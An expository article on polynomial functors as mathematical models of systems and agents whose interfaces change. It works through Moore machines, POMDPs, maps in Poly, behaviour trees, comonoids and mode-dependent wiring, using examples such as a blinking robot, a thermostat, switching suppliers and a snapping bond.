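# Polynomial functors as models of agents with changing interfaces

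## Why a fixed list of inputs and outputs is too rigid

Polynomial functors are mathematical objects that researchers use to describe how systems interact. A system here is anything whose condition, called its state, can change over time, such as a thermostat, a nerve cell, a company or a robot. Its interface consists of the outputs it can produce, which other systems can observe, and the inputs it can accept, which are outside signals that can change its state. Most mathematical models of agents fix the interface at the start. Over the past decade, a small group of mathematicians, most prominently David Spivak, has developed a theory of systems whose interfaces can change, at first with other tools and since 2020 with polynomial functors.

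### Moore machines

A dynamical system is a set of states with a rule for moving from one state to the next. A closed system runs by itself, like a counter that adds one at every step. An open system exchanges signals with its surroundings. *Poly* (Spivak, 2020) describes it as taking input that varies over time, changing its state and producing output.

The simplest open dynamical system is the Moore machine. It has a set S of states, a set A of inputs, a set B of outputs, and two functions:

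- readout: S → B, which gives the output of each state;
- update: S × A → S, which takes the current state and an input and gives the next state.

Starting from a state s₀, the machine turns a stream of inputs a₁, a₂, a₃, … into a stream of outputs by repeating two operations: bₙ = readout(sₙ), then sₙ₊₁ = update(sₙ, aₙ₊₁). Each output depends only on the current state, so an input can't affect the output until the next step.

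A simple model of an eyelid has two states, open and shut, which are also its outputs. Its inputs are dark and bright. An open eye stays open in the dark and shuts in bright light. A shut eye opens again at the next step, whatever the light. If the eye starts open and the inputs are dark, bright, bright, it stays open, then shuts, then opens again.

| Step | State and output | Input | Next state |
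|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | dark | open |
| 2 | open | bright | shut |
| 3 | shut | bright | open |

The state and output are the same in this machine, but they don't have to be. An exercise in *Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2023) describes a robot whose state includes its location, which an observer can see, and a "health meter", which the observer has to infer. The meter halves whenever the robot moves into the left half of the plane, which shortens its later moves.

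At step 3 of the eyelid's run, the machine receives "bright" even though the lid is shut. The rule for a shut eye discards that input, but the rule still had to be written, because update must have an entry for every pair of a state and an input.

### The fixed interface of a standard agent

The usual mathematical model of an agent, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), also has a fixed list of inputs and outputs. In a POMDP, an agent acts for reward without access to the full state of its world. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines a POMDP as having a finite set S of environment states, one finite set A of actions and one finite set Z of observations. At each step the environment is in a hidden state s. The agent receives an observation from Z, with probabilities O(s), and picks an action a from A. The pair (s, a) determines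 the reward R(s, a) and the probabilities T(s, a) of the next state. The definition also includes a starting distribution over states and a number of steps. The agent's policy assigns probabilities over A to every history of observations and actions.

The environment here is a probabilistic Moore machine that takes in actions and outputs observations. The agent does the reverse, taking in observations and outputting actions. For partial observability, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Åström (1965) and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). The format is also used beyond reward-driven agents. Active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers, uses POMDPs in its discrete form, and *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) likewise specifies a single "finite set of admissible actions".

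The inputs a system can receive may depend on what it is doing. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) gives the example of a person whose sense-data depend on whether their eyes are open. In a POMDP, the observation set Z is the same whether they are open or closed. A modeller can work around this by adding a "blank" observation to Z and choosing O so that every state with closed eyes yields it with certainty. This gives the right predictions, but it represents the impossibility of receiving an image only as a probability of zero, and the policy must still specify what the agent would do after a history in which it saw a landscape with its eyes closed.

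Damage raises a similar difficulty. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, 2026) mentions a sensor that loses a channel because of the input it receives. Suppose the sensor has two channels with ten levels each, so it can deliver 100 readings. After one channel dies, it can deliver only ten. A fixed set Z of readings still contains all 100, and a dead channel stuck at zero looks the same as a live one measuring zero unless the modeller included a symbol for "dead".

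An agent can also gain new actions. Smithe asks how one would model an agent as it gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car, and takes the lack of a standard answer as a reason for new theory. In a POMDP, pedalling and steering must belong to the action set A from the outset and do nothing while the person is on foot. Some versions of the decision process let the available actions depend on the state, which removes the dummy actions but still requires the whole list in advance. This requirement is tolerable for a bicycle, but much less so for a tool that nobody had thought of when the model was built.

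A fixed list of inputs and outputs can imitate a changing interface, provided that the modeller can foresee every sensor and action the agent will ever have. But the interface then no longer shows which signals the system will accept at a given moment, which one needs to know to connect it to something else. Niu and Spivak give the example of a device that reads characters from a file. As a Moore machine, it accepts either a range of characters to read or the command "continue", and it shows "done" at the end of the range. They find it "rather awkward" that a user can still send "continue" after "done", or a new range before the device has finished the old one. In their repaired version, the device also shows whether it is ready or busy, and it accepts a range when ready and only a signal to advance when busy. A file of three characters has six possible ranges, so the first design always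 accepts seven inputs, while the repaired one accepts six when ready and one when busy.

### Four kinds of change

Talk of an agent whose interface changes can mean at least four different things, and they need different mathematics.

The mildest kind of change is mode-dependence, in which the accepted inputs vary with the system's current mode. The repaired file-reader is an example. The eyelid becomes another if the open eye accepts dark and bright, while the shut eye accepts only a signal that a moment has passed. The update rule then has three entries instead of four, and none of them covers a shut eye in bright light. If the shut eye accepted no inputs, its state could never change again, which is how Niu and Spivak model a machine that halts.

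*Nesting of dynamical systems and mode-dependent networks* (Spivak and Tan, 2015) models nerve cells in the retina. Each cell has three modes (inactive, firing and recovering) and a stored number a that records how far it has adapted to light. Only an inactive cell takes a light reading x, between 0 and 1. If x − a reaches a threshold α, the cell fires and a rises by x/β, where β is a constant greater than 1; otherwise the cell stays inactive and a falls to a/β. With α = 0.3, β = 2 and a = 0.2, a reading of 0.6 makes the cell fire and raises a to 0.5. Over the next two steps the cell recovers and then becomes inactive again, while a falls to 0.25 and then 0.125. A flash that arrives while the cell is firing or recovering has no effect, because the model has no input for light in those modes.

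In the polynomial version of the theory, the inputs a system accepts may depend only on its current output. Niu and Spivak admit that this may seem limiting, but argue that an outsider must be able to tell that something has changed in order to send different signals. If the hidden state changes and the output does not, the outsider has no reason to behave differently, so the available inputs should stay the same. A sensor that fails without any change in its output does not fit this rule well.

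The connections between systems can also change while each system keeps its own interface. In Spivak's 2020 paper, a company switches between two widget suppliers. Both suppliers keep producing widgets, and the company keeps accepting one at a time, but its current choice determines whose widget arrives. In the same paper, bonds in a material break under too much force, and a person's movements determine which parts of a machine connect as they assemble it.

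Replacing the interface is a bigger change, which happens, for example, when a neuron dies or a person receives a prosthetic limb and gains new capabilities. Spivak's 2026 paper distinguishes these cases from changes in wiring because the earlier framework let connections adapt but gave every system one permanent interface. They are harder to separate from mode-dependence. A modeller who knows in advance which channels a sensor might lose can treat "damaged" as another mode, alongside "open" and "shut". But a list of modes does not by itself rule out a return from damaged to intact, whereas a description of which interface follows which can make the loss permanent.

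The last kind is chosen replacement, in which the agent selects its next interface. For example, a person chooses to get on a bicycle to do things they cannot do on foot, whereas a strong light can burn out a sensor without any decision by the agent. A model of that choice must treat interfaces as options the agent can compare, so it must specify what the agent believes about sensors and actions it does not yet have. Smithe proposes "meta-agents" that use active inference to change their own internal or external structure. His paper is an extended abstract announcing work in progress, so this kind is the least developed of the four.

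### History of the approach

Spivak and Tan's 2015 paper, published in the *Journal of Complex Networks* in 2017, gave a first general treatment of what they called mode-dependent networks. In these networks, each system has a set of modes and a function that assigns to every mode a box with its own input and output ports. When a system updates its state, its mode may change, and with it the shape of its box and the pattern of connections around it. Their main requirement was that such networks nest, meaning that a group of connected systems must also count as a single system that can be part of a larger network. Their running example was the visual system, in which eyes that blink connect to a region of the brainstem that controls the blinking.

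Five years later Spivak judged that presentation successful but "fairly ad hoc" and rebuilt it with polynomial functors, which express in one formula what outputs a system has and what inputs each output allows. In the same year Spivak set out a wider programme in *Functorial Dynamics and Interaction*, a research proposal for the Topos Institute, the research organisation where Spivak works. Its examples of "context-dependent interaction" include a robot that opens its eyes, a GPS that goes offline and a phone that moves between 4G and wifi. Spivak calls for software in which engineers could build and test such systems, and says the work is motivated by questions about the origins of control and intelligence.

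Niu and Spivak began their textbook in 2020 and taught a course from a draft in the summer of 2021. By their count, at least twelve of the fifty-nine talks at the 2022 conference on applied category theory referred to polynomial functors or close relatives. Cambridge University Press published the 488-page book (Niu and Spivak, 2025) in October 2025. Research also progressed through the changes listed above. A 2022 framework let wiring adapt to the signals passing through it, Smithe brought polynomial interfaces to active inference in 2024, and in February 2026 Spivak gave a construction for interfaces that are themselves replaced as systems interact.

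### Categories and functors

All of this work uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow, and when three or more combine, the grouping doesn't matter. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged. Sets and the functions between them form a category. Interfaces do too, if an arrow from one interface to another is a way of wiring up a system that has the first interface so that it presents the second to the outside.

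A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows. It sends identity arrows, which change nothing, to identity arrows, and combining two arrows before applying the functor gives the same result as combining them after. For example, one functor from sets to sets sends each set X to the set of ordered pairs of its elements, and each function h to the function that applies h to both members of a pair. If X is {heads, tails}, the functor sends it to a set of four pairs. If h sends heads to 1 and tails to 0, then (heads, tails) becomes (1, 0). This functor is a simple polynomial, which Niu and Spivak write as y².

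## How a polynomial describes an interface

An ordered pair of elements of a set X amounts to a function from a two-element set to X, so y², the functor of ordered pairs, is one of a family of functors y^A. For any set A, y^A sends X to the set of all functions from A to X. If A has four elements and X has three, there are 3⁴ = 81 such functions. The exponent 1 gives y, which sends X to itself. The exponent 0 gives the functor written as 1, which sends every set to a one-element set because there is exactly one function from the empty set to any given set.

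A polynomial functor, or polynomial, is a sum of such powers:

p = Σ y^{p[i]}, with one term for each i in p(1).

The sum is disjoint, so each element of p + q is an element of either p or q, labeled with the one it came from. Each term stands for one position i, an output the system can show, and its exponent p[i] is the set of directions at i, the inputs the system accepts while it shows i. For example, an eyelid that accepts dark or bright when open, and only a clock tick when shut, has the interface {open}y^{dark, bright} + {shut}y^{tick}, or y² + y for short.

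### Reading a polynomial

Applying p to a set S gives the set p(S) of all pairs (i, f), where i is a position and f is a function from p[i] to S, assigning an element of S to each direction at i. For the eyelid and S = {a, b}, p(S) has four elements with the position "open", since dark and bright can each go to a or b, and two with the position "shut". The total is 2² + 2 = 6, the value of the ordinary polynomial y² + y at y = 2.

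The notation p(1) for the set of positions comes from the same rule. If S has one element, each position allows only one function f, so p(1) has one element for each position. Applying p to the empty set gives the positions that have no directions, where a system halts.

For a file of three characters, Niu and Spivak's first file-reader has the interface 257y⁷, since it can show any of 256 characters or "done". The repaired version shows a character and either "ready" or "busy", which gives 256y⁶ + 256y. Their stopwatch has a start button at zero, lap and stop buttons while running, and start and reset buttons when stopped, so its interface is y + 2y².

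The short form 2y² doesn't show that the stopwatch's two terms have different pairs of buttons. The theory treats polynomials as interchangeable if their positions and directions match up one to one, so a button's meaning has to come from the rule that determines the response to it.

A fixed interface is a monomial By^A, where B is the set of possible outputs and A is the set of inputs allowed after every output. If we ignore its probabilities, a POMDP with actions A and observations Z pairs two monomials, Ay^Z for the agent and Zy^A for the environment.

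Computer science uses different terms for the same objects. Programmers call polynomial functors "containers", this theory's positions "shapes", and its directions "positions".

### Maps between interfaces

A map of polynomials from p to q translates one interface into another. It consists of:

- forward: p(1) → q(1), which sends each position of p to a position of q;
- back_i: q[forward(i)] → p[i], one function for each position i of p, which sends directions of q to directions of p.

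Directions run backwards, from q to p, because an outsider who deals with q can only choose among q's inputs, and the map has to turn that choice into an input that p accepts. Such a map is also commonly called a dependent lens.

Niu and Spivak illustrate the definition with a coin jar and its owner. The jar's slot is either open, in which case it takes a penny, nickel, dime or quarter, or closed, in which case it takes nothing. Its polynomial is q = y⁴ + 1. The owner is needy (and can save or spend), greedy (and can accept, reject or ask for more) or content (and can count or rest), which gives p = y³ + 2y². Their map from p to q works as follows:

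| Owner's position | Jar's position | Coins translated back |
|---|---|---|
| needy | open | penny to "spend"; nickel, dime and quarter to "save" |
| greedy | open | penny and nickel to "ask for more"; dime and quarter to "accept" |
| content | closed | none |

If the owner is greedy, the jar is open. If a nickel then arrives, the owner asks for more. No coin leads to "reject". This is allowed because a map need not use every direction of p.

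We can count the maps from p to q by counting the choices at each position of p. A needy owner has two options. If the jar is to be open, each of the four coins can go to either option, which gives 2⁴ = 16 choices. If the jar is to be closed, there are no coins to assign, which adds one more choice. The total of 17 is q(2), the value of q at the owner's set of two options. The same reasoning gives 82 choices for the greedy owner and 17 for the content one, so there are 17 × 82 × 17 = 23,698 maps. In general, a map from p to q amounts to a choice, for each position i of p, of an element of q(p[i]).

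Some pairs of interfaces have no map between them. A map from the jar, y⁴ + 1, to a jar that always takes coins, y⁴, would need a function from the four coins to the closed jar's set of inputs, and no such function exists because that set is empty. An outer interface therefore can't accept inputs when the system inside it has halted, but it can if that system still accepts a tick.

Two maps combine by applying their forward functions in order and their backward functions in reverse order. Polynomials and these maps form a category called **Poly**. The official definition of an arrow in **Poly** is a natural transformation, a way of turning elements of p(S) into elements of q(S) that works uniformly for every set S. A map sends (i, f) to the pair consisting of forward(i) and the function that applies back_i and then f. The Yoneda lemma, a standard result in category theory, shows that every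 natural transformation between polynomials arises in this way.

### Three descriptions of a Moore machine

A Moore machine has states S, outputs B and inputs A. For each state s, the readout gives an output in B and the update gives a function from A to S. The set By^A(S) consists of all such pairs, so the machine is a single function from S to By^A(S).

A function from a set S to p(S) is a coalgebra for p. In this form the two-input eyelid of the previous section consists of two entries:

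- open ↦ (open; dark ↦ open, bright ↦ shut);
- shut ↦ (shut; dark ↦ open, bright ↦ open).

The third description uses the polynomial Sy^S, which has one position for every state and, at each position, one direction for every state. Each position stands for a system's current state, and each direction stands for a possible next state. A map from Sy^S to By^A has a forward function from S to B, which is the readout. For each state s, it also has a backward function from A to S, which is the update at s.

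Spivak (2020) states that the three descriptions are equivalent for monomials and prefers the third, because it keeps both the machine and its interface inside **Poly**. The last two descriptions, however, apply to any polynomial p. By the counting rule above, a map from Sy^S to p amounts to a choice of one element of p(S) for every state, which is a coalgebra S → p(S). In *Learners' Languages*, Spivak (2021) uses this general version to define a dynamical system with interface p.

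A machine on a general p still has a readout, which now goes from S to p(1). But it has a separate update function for each state s, from p[readout(s)] to S. This function is defined on exactly the inputs that the system accepts in that state.

### A robot that shuts its eyes

Suppose a robot can receive one of four images (dim, face, lamp or sun) while its eyes are open, and only a tick while they are shut. Its interface is p = y⁴ + y. A simple version with three states keeps its eyes open until it sees the sun, then shuts them for two steps.

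| State | Position shown | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| awake | open | dim, face or lamp | awake |
| awake | open | sun | rest 1 |
| rest 1 | shut | tick | rest 2 |
| rest 2 | shut | tick | awake |

This robot needs six rules, four for the waking state and one for each resting state. On the fixed interface 2y⁴, where every position accepts four images, it would need twelve.

Counting the possible machines shows how much y⁴ + y excludes compared with 2y⁴. With three states, each state of a machine on y⁴ + y has 3⁴ + 3 = 84 possible entries, 81 with the eyes open and 3 with them shut, so there are 84³ = 592,704 machines. On 2y⁴, each state has 2 × 81 = 162 possible entries, so there are 162³ = 4,251,528 machines.

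A map from y⁴ + y to 2y⁴ keeps "open" and "shut" as they are and sends all four images back to "tick" when the eyes are shut. It turns each of the 592,704 machines on y⁴ + y into a different machine on 2y⁴. The results are the padded machines that ignore the image whenever their eyes are shut, about 14% of all machines on 2y⁴. The other 3,658,824 have at least one state in which the robot reacts to an image with its eyes shut, and a modeller who works with 2y⁴ has to rule them out by hand. Adding a fifth "blank" image, the workaround for POMDPs described earlier, makes the problem worse because the interface becomes 2y⁵, which has 486³ = 114,791,256 machines.

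A large enough fixed interface can still imitate every machine on the polynomial, but the polynomial prevents a modeller from writing down impossible cases. A second robot, from Niu and Spivak, moves on a square grid by at most one step along each axis. It has four available moves in a corner, six along an edge and nine elsewhere, counting staying still. On a seven-by-seven grid, the interface is 4y⁴ + 20y⁶ + 25y⁹. The monomial 49y⁹ would instead offer nine moves at every position, so the modeller would have to decide what happens when the robot walks into a wall.

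Like a fixed interface, though, p must contain from the start every position the robot will show and every input it will accept. It can therefore describe an agent that acquires a new sense only if the modeller anticipated that sense.

### Changes that the system does not show

In a machine on any polynomial, the state affects the accepted inputs only through the position shown. "Rest 1" and "rest 2" are different states, since one leads to a further step with the eyes shut and the other to waking. Both show "shut", so both accept only a tick. A system therefore needs at least as many positions as it has different sets of accepted inputs, and an interface with one position, y^A, allows no mode-dependence.

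Suppose the sun burns out the robot's camera while its eyes stay open. If the blind robot still shows "open", the interface still gives it four images. A modeller can respond in at least three ways.

One way is to reveal the damage by adding a position. The interface {open and working}y⁴ + {open and blind}y + {shut}y, or y⁴ + 2y, suits a robot with a fault light. Other systems can detect that it is blind and adjust what they send. Another way is to keep y⁴ + y and put the damage into the update rule, so that in the blind state all four images lead to the same next state. This is closer to the physics of a dead camera, since light still strikes the lens, but it brings back the dummy entries that the polynomial was meant to remove. The third way is to treat the camera and the rest of the robot as two systems wired together. The camera can then show "no signal" to the rest of the robot without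 showing anything to the outside world.

Niu and Spivak defend this restriction on the premise that an interface should capture everything about how a system interacts with its surroundings. The premise is reasonable for a shut eye, where the lid that blocks the light is itself visible. It is less natural when a sender acts without looking first. For example, a letter can reach a house after the tenant has moved away, and the sender learns of the move later or never. A polynomial model has to keep the letter's arrival as a direction even when nobody lives there, with an update that leaves the letter unread. The theory therefore distinguishes inputs that cannot arrive from inputs that arrive and have no effect, and the interface changes only when an input can no longer arrive. In many sensor and tool failures, inputs still arrive but have no effect, or the failure looks that way from outside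 until someone adds a way to report it.

### Behaviour trees

An outsider who sees only a machine's positions cannot tell which state it is in, but can record how it responds to inputs. A behaviour tree collects every response the machine could give from a starting state. The root is the position the machine shows first. It has one branch for each direction at that position, and each branch leads to the position the machine shows after receiving that direction as input. The tree keeps branching in this way, and a path ends only if it reaches a position with no directions.

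The tree for the robot in "rest 2" has "shut" at its root, with a single branch, the tick, leading to "open". Of the four branches from that node, dim, face and lamp lead to "open" again, and sun leads to "shut". The tree for "rest 1" begins with "shut" twice, then "open".

The variety of possible trees depends on the polynomial. Spivak's 2021 paper gives two small cases. If p = y^A for a non-empty set A, there is only one tree, because every node has the same label and the same branches. If p = {go}y + {stop}, or y + 1, a tree is a sequence of "go"s that either ends in "stop" or continues forever. There is one tree for each finite number of "go"s, including zero, and one for the infinite sequence. For a monomial By^A, a tree amounts to a function that assigns an output in B to every finite list of inputs from A, including the empty list.

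The number of possible trees for the robot grows quickly with each round of input. If the trees are cut off after the first position, there are two, "open" and "shut". With one round of input added, an open root has four branches that can each end in either position, and a shut root has one, which gives p(2) = 2⁴ + 2 = 18 trees. After another round there are p(18) = 18⁴ + 18 = 104,994. Spivak's 2020 paper describes a tree cut off in this way as a strategy in a game. The system moves by choosing a position, the opponent replies by choosing a direction there, and the strategy fixes the system's next position for every reply.

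The complete trees are the states of a coalgebra for p. A tree's position is the label at its root, and each direction leads to the subtree at the end of the corresponding branch. This is the terminal coalgebra, and its states are all the behaviours that p allows.

A morphism from a coalgebra on S to a coalgebra on T, both for the same p, is a function h: S → T that meets two conditions. The states s and h(s) must have the same position, and if a direction takes s to s′, the same direction must take h(s) to h(s′). A coalgebra is terminal if every coalgebra for p has exactly one morphism to it. The coalgebra of trees is terminal, and the morphism to it sends each state to its behaviour tree.

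Two states, in the same machine or in different ones, behave alike when they have the same tree, because no sequence of inputs can make them show different positions. A second robot could replace "awake" with two states, "day" and "night", both with open eyes. A dim image switches it between them, a face or lamp leaves it where it is, and the sun sends it from either one to "rest 1". The second robot has four states and the first has three, but the function that sends "day" and "night" to "awake", and each resting state to itself, is a morphism. If the second robot starts in "day" and the first in "awake", an outsider cannot tell them apart.

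For machines with finitely many states, checking whether two states behave the same takes finitely many steps. The procedure first groups the states by the position they show. It then splits any group in which some input sends two members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. In the first robot, the initial groups are {awake} and {rest 1, rest 2}. A tick takes "rest 1" to a shut state and "rest 2" to an open one, so the second group splits, and all three states behave differently.

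Spivak warns in the 2021 paper against confusing morphisms of coalgebras with maps of polynomials. A morphism needs only a function from S to T, while a map from Sy^S to Ty^T also needs functions from T back to S. In the example of the two robots, these functions would have to send "awake" to either "day" or "night", and the morphism does not determine which.

Comparing agents' behaviour also depends on their interfaces. The robot on y⁴ + y and its padded counterpart on 2y⁴ have trees of different shapes, since the padded tree has four branches at every shut node instead of one. Comparing them requires first translating one agent into the other's interface with a map of polynomials. Even then, equal trees show only that the two agents respond alike from outside, since one may plan its responses while the other looks them up in a table. Every node of a behaviour tree takes its label from the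 same p, so the tree describes everything an agent might do with its current interface but doesn't describe any interface it might acquire.

### State systems that keep a history

Describing a machine as a map from Sy^S to p works only if the directions of Sy^S carry the same names as its positions, so that choosing the direction s′ means moving to the state s′. But maps of polynomials don't depend on these names. Niu and Spivak point out that {4, 6}y^{4, 6} and {3, 5}y^{6, 7} are isomorphic, and so interchangeable in **Poly**, although only the first makes sense as a set of states with moves between them.

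A comonoid in **Poly** is a polynomial with two further pieces of structure. The first picks out, at every position, the direction that means "stay here". The second gives the position each direction leads to and combines any two successive moves into one. Combining a move with staying must leave the move unchanged, and when three moves combine, the grouping must not matter. These are the rules for a category, and Danel Ahman and Tarmo Uustalu proved that comonoids in **Poly** are exactly categories. The positions are the objects, and the directions at each position are the arrows that leave that object.

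Spivak's 2020 definition of a mode-dependent system uses this result. Such a system consists of a comonoid C, which is its state system, and a map from C to an interface p. Sy^S is the special case of a category with exactly one arrow from each state to every state. Each input selects an arrow, and successive arrows combine, so a sequence of inputs produces one arrow that records the history. In Sy^S, that arrow records only the start and end states, not the path between them.

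A category with a single object can hold a fuller record. Let its arrows be the numbers in ℕ = {0, 1, 2, …}, combined by addition, so that C = y^ℕ. Connect it to an interface that accepts dim or sun, and assign 0 to dim and 1 to sun. After the inputs sun, dim, sun, the combined arrow is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, the number of times sun has appeared. The system stays in one state throughout, so the count does not affect its output and would have to be part of the state to do so.

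Arrows can also be missing, which matters more for damage. Suppose the lid of the robot's eye can jam shut for good. Let the state system have two objects, "working", which shows open eyes, and "jammed", which shows shut eyes. Besides the arrows for staying put, it has one arrow from "working" to "jammed" and none back. Each of the four images can either leave the lid working or jam it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 machines on y⁴ + y, and a jammed lid never reopens in any of them because the comonoid has no arrow back. The ordinary state system on the same two states allows 32 machines that show the same positions, and in half of them a tick frees the lid. A modeller can choose a machine from the other half, but the ordinary state system doesn't require it.

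This kind of permanence is a property of the states and does not change p. The definition also does not change the notion of behaviour, because every object of C still has a behaviour tree, given by what the system shows after each sequence of inputs. Perhaps for that reason, most later work does not use the definition. Spivak sets comonoids aside in the same paper when turning to wiring, and the 2021 paper returns to coalgebras.

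## Connecting systems when the wiring depends on what they show

A polynomial describes the interface of a single system, but what an agent can do depends on how other systems connect to it. To connect several systems, we first place their interfaces side by side and then apply a map of polynomials to the combined interface.

### Systems side by side

The parallel product of two polynomials p and q, also called the Dirichlet product, is

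p ⊗ q = Σ y^{p[i] × q[j]}, with one term for each pair of positions i in p(1) and j in q(1).

At every step, the pair shows one position and receives one direction for each part. Two of the robots that can shut their eyes, each with the interface y⁴ + y, have the product y¹⁶ + 2y⁴ + y. When both have their eyes open, the pair accepts 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of images. When only one does, the pair accepts four combinations, each an image for that robot and a tick for the other. When neither does, the pair accepts only a tick for each robot.

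Ordinary multiplication adds exponents instead of multiplying them, which here gives y⁸ + 2y⁵ + y². Niu and Spivak use this product to model a single set of states with two interfaces, such as a machine with two control panels, where each input arrives through only one interface.

If the parts have state sets S and T, the pair has state set S × T, and each part updates its state using its own direction. The robot on a seven-by-seven grid is such a pair, with one part for the row and one for the column. A robot on a line of seven squares has two moves at each end and three elsewhere, so its interface is 2y² + 5y³. The parallel product of this polynomial with itself is 4y⁴ + 20y⁶ + 25y⁹, which is the interface of the grid robot.

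Under the formula, a pair of systems halts when either part halts. A halted part has no directions, so pairing it with a part that has four gives 4 × 0 = 0 directions, or y⁴ ⊗ 1 = 1. For the rest of a group to continue after one member stops, the modeller has to give that member a position that still accepts a tick. This position contributes a factor of y, which leaves the rest of the group unchanged because p ⊗ y is the same as p.

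### Wiring diagrams as maps

The parts of a parallel product run at the same time but don't affect each other. Interaction comes from a map p₁ ⊗ p₂ → q, where q is the outer interface of the connected systems. The map's backward functions can assign each part a direction that depends on the positions of all the parts, so one part's output can become another part's input.

Engineers usually draw such connections as a wiring diagram, with a box for each system and wires between the boxes. A standard example, which Spivak also uses, has a controller and a plant, the system under control. Let the plant be a heated room and the controller a thermostat. Write A for the set of possible weathers, B for the heater settings and C for the temperatures. The thermostat reads a temperature and shows a setting, so its interface is By^C. The room receives the weather and the setting and shows its temperature,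 so its interface is Cy^{A×B}. From outside, the whole takes in weather and shows a temperature, which gives Cy^A. The diagram is then a map By^C ⊗ Cy^{A×B} → Cy^A with two functions:

- forward: (b, c) ↦ c, so the outside sees only the temperature;
- back at (b, c): a ↦ (c, (a, b)), so the thermostat receives the temperature, and the room receives the weather and the setting.

Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on after a reading below 20 degrees and off after any other reading. In cold weather the room loses one degree per step, and a running heater adds two.

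| Step | Setting shown | Temperature shown | Weather | Thermostat receives | Room receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 19 | cold | 19 | cold, off |
| 2 | on | 18 | cold | 18 | cold, on |
| 3 | on | 19 | cold | 19 | cold, on |
| 4 | on | 20 | cold | 20 | cold, on |
| 5 | off | 21 | cold | 21 | cold, off |

The temperature overshoots to 21 because the thermostat's response to a reading appears one step later. The map gives only the routes, not this behaviour, and would connect any other thermostat and room with the same interfaces in the same way.

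The connected thermostat and room have their own interface, so the pair can be a box in a larger diagram. Suppose the weather is a system with interface Ay, which shows the current weather and accepts only a tick. A map Cy^A ⊗ Ay → y passes the weather to the pair. The outer interface y has one position and one direction, so outsiders see nothing change and can only let time pass. Combining this map with the earlier one gives a single map from all three interfaces to y. A modeller would get the same map by wiring the thermostat, room and weather together at once. Niu and Spivak set an exercise in which boxes for multiplication, division with remainder and the constants 7 and 10 form one larger box. A second diagram around that box makes it output the decimal digits of 1/7, with a zero between consecutive digits.

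### The buyer and two suppliers

The functions in an ordinary wiring diagram only copy, discard or rearrange signals, and they do so in the same way at every step. A map of polynomials may use any functions, so the source of an input can depend on what the parts are showing.

Spivak's example of a company that switches suppliers needs three interfaces. The buyer has 2y^W, where W is the set of kinds of widget: it names supplier 1 or supplier 2 and receives one widget. Each supplier has Wy, so it shows a widget and accepts only a tick. The wiring is a map

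2y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy → y.

Only one forward function is possible, since y has a single position. The backward functions assign a widget to every combination of a name n and two widgets w₁ and w₂, which amounts to one function from 2 × W × W to W. Spivak uses the function that sends (n, w₁, w₂) to wₙ, the widget of the supplier that the buyer names. With two kinds of widget, red and blue, the full table for this function has eight entries.

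| Widgets shown by suppliers 1 and 2 | Buyer names 1 | Buyer names 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | red | red |
| red, blue | red | blue |
| blue, red | blue | red |
| blue, blue | blue | blue |

All three interfaces are monomials. The buyer accepts the same widgets whichever supplier it names, so connections can change even if the systems they connect aren't mode-dependent.

Each of the eight entries can be red or blue, so there are 2⁸ = 256 maps between these interfaces. Two of them are fixed wirings, "always supplier 1" and "always supplier 2". In two more, the choice of supplier depends only on the name, and the buyer gets its widget either from the supplier it names or from the other one. In another twelve, the buyer always receives a widget that some supplier is showing, but which supplier it comes from depends on the widgets, as in a rule that delivers blue whenever either supplier shows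 blue. The remaining 240 maps have at least one entry in which the buyer receives a widget that neither supplier is showing, such as a blue one when both show red.

Most maps can convert or create signals as well as route them, so they are not wirings in the everyday sense. This is useful for modelling a noisy cable or a customs office that repaints widgets. But if goods in the model must not appear from nothing, the modeller has to add that constraint, because the polynomials don't include it.

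The count also shows that the buyer's power to choose comes from the map. Under "always supplier 1", the buyer can still name supplier 2, but doing so has no effect. The suppliers can't find out whether the buyer took their widget, because the only input they accept is a tick. To tell them, the modeller would have to change their interfaces to Wy², with the directions "sold" and "unsold", and extend the map to send these directions.

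In Niu and Spivak's later version, supplier 1 makes gizmos, from a set G, and supplier 2 makes widgets, from a set W. The buyer's interface becomes {1}y^G + {2}y^W, so its position now determines both which supplier it is wired to and which kind of goods it can accept.

### Connections that form and break

A breaking bond also combines the two kinds of change. Niu and Spivak model two joined blocks, each with the interface Fy^{F×F} + {snapped}y^F, where the set F of possible forces is the whole numbers from 0 up. While the bond holds, each block shows the force it exerts on its neighbour, and receives the neighbour's force and a force from outside. Once the bond snaps, each block receives only the outside force. If the two blocks' forces on each other total 100 or more, both blocks switch to the snapped state. Otherwise, each block passes the outside force it has just received on to its neighbour.

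Suppose the blocks exert forces of 30 and 40 on each other while outside forces of 60 and 50 arrive. The blocks' forces add up to 70, which is below the threshold, so at the next step the blocks exert 60 and 50. These add up to 110, and the bond breaks. It never re-forms, because every input to a snapped block leaves it snapped.

The two blocks compare the same sum with the same threshold, so if they start joined, neither can snap without the other. The map still needs entries for the case where only one has snapped, because it must cover every pair of positions. Niu and Spivak fill these entries arbitrarily. Mode-dependent interfaces remove the dummy entries from each system's update rule, but the wiring can still need some.

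The example of picking up chalk is closer to an agent that gains an ability. The hand shows whether it is up or down and whether it is pressed or unpressed, and it receives the chalk's height as input, so its interface is 4y². The chalk shows whether it is held and whether it is up or down. When loose, it accepts only "pressed" or "unpressed"; when held, it also accepts the hand's height. Its interface is therefore 2y² + 2y⁴. The wiring passes the hand's pressure to loose chalk only if the two are at the same height, and otherwise sends "unpressed". Loose chalk falls unless the hand presses it.

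| Step | Hand shows | Chalk shows | Chalk receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down, pressed | loose, down | pressed |
| 2 | up, pressed | held, down | up, pressed |
| 3 | up, unpressed | held, up | up, unpressed |
| 4 | up, unpressed | loose, up | unpressed |
| 5 | up, unpressed | loose, down | unpressed |

At step 2, the output "up, pressed" lifts the chalk. The same output at step 1 would have left the chalk where it was. The hand's polynomial is 4y² throughout, but its outputs can have different effects once it takes hold of the chalk.

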